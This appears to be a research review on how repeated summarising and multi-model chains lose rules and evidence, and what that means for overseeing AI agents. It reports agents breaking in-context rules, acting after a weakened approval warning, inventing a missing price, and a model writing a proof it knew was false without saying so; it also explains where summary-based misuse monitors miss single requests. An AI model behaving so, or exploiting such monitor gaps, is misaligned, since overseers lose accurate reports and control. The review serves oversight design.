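Changing the agent did not lower the score here, and repeated summarising accounted for 1.82 of the 2.59 points lost, or 70%. The share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which extracted less from the full record when it wrote its notes.

These shares are probably somewhat too high, because Liu chose the ten games for their large losses, and some of those losses will have been due to bad luck. Across all 56 games, writing notes from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61%. Writing from the record therefore removes most, but not all, of the loss for the stronger models.

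When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note included it only 14% of the time. A player may need to see a lamp blink under different conditions to learn what the blinking means. If the note leaves out the first observation, the next player has nothing to compare its own with.

Telling the writers to revise the inherited note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference, but giving them more space helped. With 1,500-character notes written from earlier notes, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 3.83 on the ten hard games, slightly higher than with 300-character notes written from the full record. Liu suggests that longer notes work because they have room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

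### Protecting the rules

Because a user's constraints are usually short, the harness can store them separately from the summary of the work. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness attached after every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the setting, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

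Asking for better summaries worked much less well than keeping a separate list. When Wang and colleagues told the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint, the share it kept in the chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3, while the separate list captured 90%. A likely reason is that the extractor reads one message at a time, whereas the summariser has to find one sentence in 100,000 tokens.

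The extractor may do worse in ordinary conversation than it did in this test. The test's constraints were easy to recognise because they began with "For the rest of this session", but people often express lasting wishes less clearly. The extractor also never removes anything from its list, so a rule the user has withdrawn could stay in force.

Chen's remedy, *constraint pinning*, puts each rule back into the context word for word after every compaction. It reduced violations from 30% to 0% across the seven models and added about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in an uncompacted history. Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well, provided the harness doesn't compact that prompt.

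Before rules can be pinned, a person or program has to identify them, as Wang and colleagues' extractor does. Even then, a model can break a rule that is in its context, as gpt-oss did in 13 of the 100 inbox sessions. Rules were easier to follow in Chen's tasks because each task ended with a single action right after the rule reappeared, while the inbox agent had hundreds of emails to process. For an action like deleting email, a confirmation step in the mail software would be safer, since it works whatever the context contains.

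### Going back to the record

A list of rules can't preserve a half-understood observation, so agents doing open-ended work also need some access to a record of what happened. Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the working context and giving it to whichever model writes the next summary.

Salle and colleagues tried something similar. Before each compaction, their harness saved the full history to a file, and the summary included the file's location. This didn't improve any model's scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The two results are compatible because Liu gave the record to the model writing the note, whereas Salle and colleagues left the agent to decide whether to open the file. An agent that has lost a rule or a clue has no particular reason to look for it. Compaction had also hardly affected two of the models' scores, so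 those models had little to gain.

Liu's approach requires the record to fit in the writer's context window. The records of eight short games fit, but the record of a long task may not, which is why compaction exists. A harness could summarise a long record in sections, always working from the original text. Liu's results suggest this would lose less than summarising summaries, but clues that only make sense together could still end up in different sections.

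A less demanding use of the record is to check each summary before discarding the history. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent keep working from its full history while the model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the agent's latest steps, and if the summary lacks something those steps relied on, the system repairs it. In one of the paper's examples of a faulty summary, the agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave a second file alone. The summary changed this instruction to removing them everywhere, which broke the program. About 90% of failures were omissions rather than distortions like this one.

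The check raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points on coding and web-browsing tasks with two fairly small open models. On coding tasks, writing the summary in parallel without the check gave almost no improvement, so the gain came from the check. The check covers only the two to four steps that the agent typically completes while the model writes the summary. That is enough for facts in immediate use, but the summary could still omit a rule about deleting email if the agent was doing something else at the time.

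## What follows for oversight that passes text through several models?

Checking AI work through a series of models lets people oversee far more text than they could read, but each pass can remove evidence that a decision depends on. The best-supported protection is to let the last reader, whether a person or a model, consult the original record. Agreement between models, or a text that has stopped changing, is much weaker evidence that the text is sound than a check against that record.

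*Multi-pass oversight* means routing text through several model steps, such as a summary, a critique, a revision and a verdict, before a person decides. Three designs already in use rewrite the evidence at different points.

### Critique and revision against written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had a model correct its own harmful answers using 16 written principles. The model first answered a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The model went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each of 182,831 prompts, and the researchers trained a new model on the revisions. People supplied the principles but did not label which answers were harmful.

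Each round starts from the prompt and the latest revision, so someone who reads only the final answer can't tell what the model first wrote.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and later gains were harder to see. A scoring model trained on human preferences rated the answers as more harmless but less helpful after every revision. Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable near the top of the scale, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

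Even the largest model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, and its revisions were about as harmless without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but a reader can learn little from an inaccurate critique about why the answer changed.

Critic models now also check text meant for human readers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AI conference AAAI-26, in which a critic model rated the quality of machine-written reviews. The organisers also used a separate tool to check 100 randomly chosen reviews for invented references. The reference check is probably more informative, because a critic model as lenient as the reviewing model wouldn't detect that leniency. At another conference, machine-written reviews gave papers slightly higher scores than human reviews did.

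### Summaries that let people judge a whole book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, worked on texts too long for anyone to check quickly. They cut each book into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised about a dozen of those summaries at a time, and repeated this until only one summary remained. People trained the model by comparing pairs of summaries at every level.

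These people judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which at the upper levels was a set of summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. If they had read it, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much. But a summary could earn a high rating while repeating an error from the level below. Summaries of whole books scored well below those from any individual step, and only slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries got 6 out of 7.

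In one case, the model wrongly reported a marriage proposal after seeing only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A judge at the next level would have had no reason to doubt the report, since marriage proposals are common in that novel. Wu and colleagues also point out that a clue in a mystery may look too minor to include until a later chapter explains it.

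They suggest that readers can follow a doubtful fact back down the levels to the original text. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs have built a tool around a similar idea (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). It divides an agent's work into labelled phases and links each label to the source. The researchers tried it on a run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a machine-learning paper.

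Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs received the label for forming hypotheses. The agent may have rarely formed any, or the labels may have missed them because each output could have only one label. A reviewer can open the linked passages to find out. The labels are less informative about the agent's helpers, which produced 89% of the tokens, because they describe what the main agent asked each helper to do, not what the helper did.

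### Monitoring users through summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button could come from someone testing software or from a click farm, which uses fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Telling them apart often takes many interactions.

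The system first summarises each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then summarises hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and cites representative interactions. A person reads the result and, if it looks worrying, opens the cited prompts and a random sample of prompts.

Staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm that its list hadn't explicitly covered.

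These rates are good enough to find a click farm, because the evidence is spread over many interactions, but they are less reassuring for a single dangerous request. If 2% of summaries are incomplete, a user with 300 interactions would have about six incomplete summaries, and the dangerous request could be missing from one of them. Human review would probably miss it too, because reviewers open the original prompts only after they see something concerning in a summary. Sumers and colleagues tested the system's harm ratings against the conclusions of these reviews, so misuse that a summary left out wouldn't have counted as a miss.

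C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* lists influence operations among the harms that Anthropic's hierarchical summaries help detect. Anthropic's Clio system groups summaries of conversations from many users. *Clio* (2024) reports that raters who checked summaries against the original conversations found 98% accurate for conversations already flagged as potentially harmful and 93% accurate for randomly chosen ones.

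In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reports using the transcript tools Clio and Docent to review the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic found cases where it had accidentally set an impossible task. In one, the model worked out that a theorem was false, then wrote a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem. A summary based only on the answer couldn't have shown that the model knew the theorem was false.

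*Urania* (2025) rebuilds a Clio-style system with *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that the output depends very little on any one person's data. It sorts about 4,000 summaries under about 70 headings. The output is useful for learning what many people do, but the guarantee makes it harder to find something only one person did.

### A warning that has to survive six passes

As an illustration, suppose a warning survives each pass with a probability of 0.95, and each pass sees only the previous version. The chance that it reaches the reader after six passes is

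$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

To raise that to 95%, each pass would have to keep the warning 99.1% of the time. Alternatively, the last model could work from the original text, and then only that model would need to keep the warning, 95% of the time.

The calculation assumes that every pass is equally risky, even for whatever survived the earlier passes. When strong models relayed work briefs, most of the loss happened at the first conversion, so a real chain might do better than calculated. A chain that also shortens the text each time could do much worse.

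Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to a warning when one agent hands work to another. In one example, a reviewer finds that nobody has approved the release of a document. The handoff note mentions the missing approval only as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. A search for the word "approval" would have counted the warning as preserved.

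The reviewer had correctly identified the problem in every case tested. A light summary weakened or removed the restriction 25% of the time, and in a separate test, compression over several handoffs did so 97% of the time. The tasks were artificial, and a single model response simulated the whole series of handoffs, so these aren't rates for ordinary systems.

Sun and colleagues repaired 64 damaged notes by restoring the full statement of the restriction, including who could lift it and what to do in the meantime. The next agent then recognised the restriction in 99% of runs, up from 6%, and forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. An instruction to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 2% but left the notes damaged, so someone who looked only at the final action would have wrongly concluded that the handoffs had worked.

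A later pass can't recover what an earlier one removed unless it sees the source. This follows from the data-processing inequality, and *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests it directly in oversight. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk, including four kinds that left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those faults, depending on the kind.

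The judge flagged some of these faults, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often because its input was identical in both cases. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

### When the reviewers agree

Suppose, again as an illustration, that three reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in

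$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%$$

of cases. If they share the same blind spot, all three miss it in 20% of cases, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. A panel between these extremes might act as one reviewer on half of all flaws and independently on the rest. All three would then miss 10.4%, which is 13 times the independent figure. Different models have many ideas in common, so real panels probably fall somewhere between the extremes.

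Shared errors can mislead a summary of many sources in the same way. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a literature in which careful papers are each right with probability $q$, while the remaining papers, a share $s$, copy the answer of one AI. Suppose the AI is wrong and the summary reports the majority view. In a large literature, the correct answer keeps its majority only if

$$(1-s)\,q > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s < 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

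If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the summary goes wrong once copies make up more than 37.5% of the literature. Counting each copy as half a paper would raise that limit to about 55%, but someone would first have to identify the copies.

Repeated checks by one model are the extreme case of checks that share a blind spot. In the *Transect* example, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times and gave 82% of them the same research-activity label every time. The agent that produced the outputs ran on the same model. Pilditch and colleagues stress that consistent labels aren't necessarily correct. Showing that they are correct would require comparing them with something like validated human labels.

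A stable text hasn't necessarily been verified, since models that revise their own answers sometimes settle on wrong ones. In Liu's chains of notes, when one of the two strongest models stated a rule wrongly, the next note corrected the error only 16% to 20% of the time.

The agent in the *Transect* example had to review its own paper and judge it worthy of acceptance before submitting it. This self-review used more than half of the tokens in the analysis. Pilditch and colleagues then looked up the paper's 46 references in three public databases. They verified 20, found only a matching title for another 8 and couldn't confirm 18. For a human-written paper on the same problem, they couldn't confirm 4 of 69 references. A missing database entry doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but many of the agent's references were still in doubt after the self-review.

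### The case for summaries

Many oversight tasks involve more text than anyone could read. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read the *Transect* run. The realistic alternatives to a summary are a small sample or no review, and a small sample would probably miss a pattern as spread out as a click farm.

Strong models may also lose very little. Anthropic's 96% and 98% ratings came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models probably do better. If each pass kept a warning 99.9% of the time, the warning would survive six passes 99.4% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash came close to that when it relayed work briefs and was told to keep every fact.

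However, a summary for oversight has to leave most things out, and models lost far more when the instruction let them choose what was important. Making models more capable also helps less with evidence that nobody has understood yet. As models improved in Liu's experiment, the largest losses moved to harder games. Summaries are therefore good for finding known kinds of misuse and large patterns, but a summary that reports nothing unusual is weak evidence that nothing unusual happened.

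### Which design choices have evidence behind them?

Only some of the obvious safeguards have direct evidence from oversight:

| Design choice | Evidence from oversight |
|---|---|
| Keep the original | Tested with a model judge on a simulated support desk |
| Show differences between versions | None, inferred from document editing |
| Cite source passages | Tested with small groups of people, with mixed results |
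| Store rules separately | Tested in simulated handoffs between agents |
| Use different reviewers | Little, mostly inferred from overlap between models |
| Limit the number of passes | Little, mostly inferred from revision and agent tasks |
| Plant test items | Tested on single judges, but not to measure survival through a whole chain |

The system should first keep the original, because citations and comparisons between versions depend on it. This mostly requires storage. But Salle and colleagues' coding agents gained nothing from having the full history in a file, so the system should also give the reviewer the record or require a check against it.

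Showing readers what changed between versions should work well for edited documents, because it exposes wrong entries they would otherwise miss. It is much less useful for summaries and paraphrases, where nearly every word changes.

Citations help people less than one might expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only three participants noticed.

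The second study compared three formats for summarizing an agent's finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

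In the third study, an improved version of the list helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the original interface. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described oversight in practice as spot-checking, so a design that depends on people opening every citation is unlikely to work.

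Models can check citations more patiently than people, but a source doesn't guarantee that a statement is right. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) tested two model judges on entries from agents' summaries. Both were better at telling whether an entry had a source than whether it was correct. When one judge said an entry had a source, it was right 97% of the time, but it recognised only 64% of the entries that had one. Citations also can't reveal omissions, so Anthropic's reviewers are right to read random prompts as well as the cited ones.

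Storing rules separately has stronger support. Summaries often drop an agent's constraints, and *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with privacy. A 25-word summary kept nearly all the facts the next agent needed but weakened or dropped many of the limits on who could see them. Adding a separate list of who could see each item reduced leaks to 0 of 48 with both main models. With a deliberately wrong list, there were 44 leaks, so the method depends on a correct list. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends copying standing rules from their source after every summary, which at least keeps correct rules from changing.

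Choosing reviewers from different model families could reduce shared blind spots, but the size of the benefit is unknown. Giving reviewers different evidence is probably more useful. One could read the original, another could run tests and a third could look up references, so that even three copies of one model wouldn't all depend on the same summary. Withholding the author's revision history from the judge also helps, since judges that shared it drifted away from human ratings.

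A limit on passes should cap the number of times models rewrite the evidence. A chain of six summaries would count as six passes, but six reviewers who all read the original would add none. Early results in *Constitutional AI* suggest that most of the benefit of revision comes from the first one or two rounds.

A team can measure these losses in a working system by inserting known warnings at the start and counting how many reach the person who decides. Mohammadi's results show that the test also needs clean cases, because without them a judge that raises alarms at random will seem to be finding faults. The warnings should vary in wording and importance, and the count should include only those that still tell the reader what must not happen. The test needs many warnings, since even if all 100 planted warnings arrive, the true loss rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the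 95% confidence interval.
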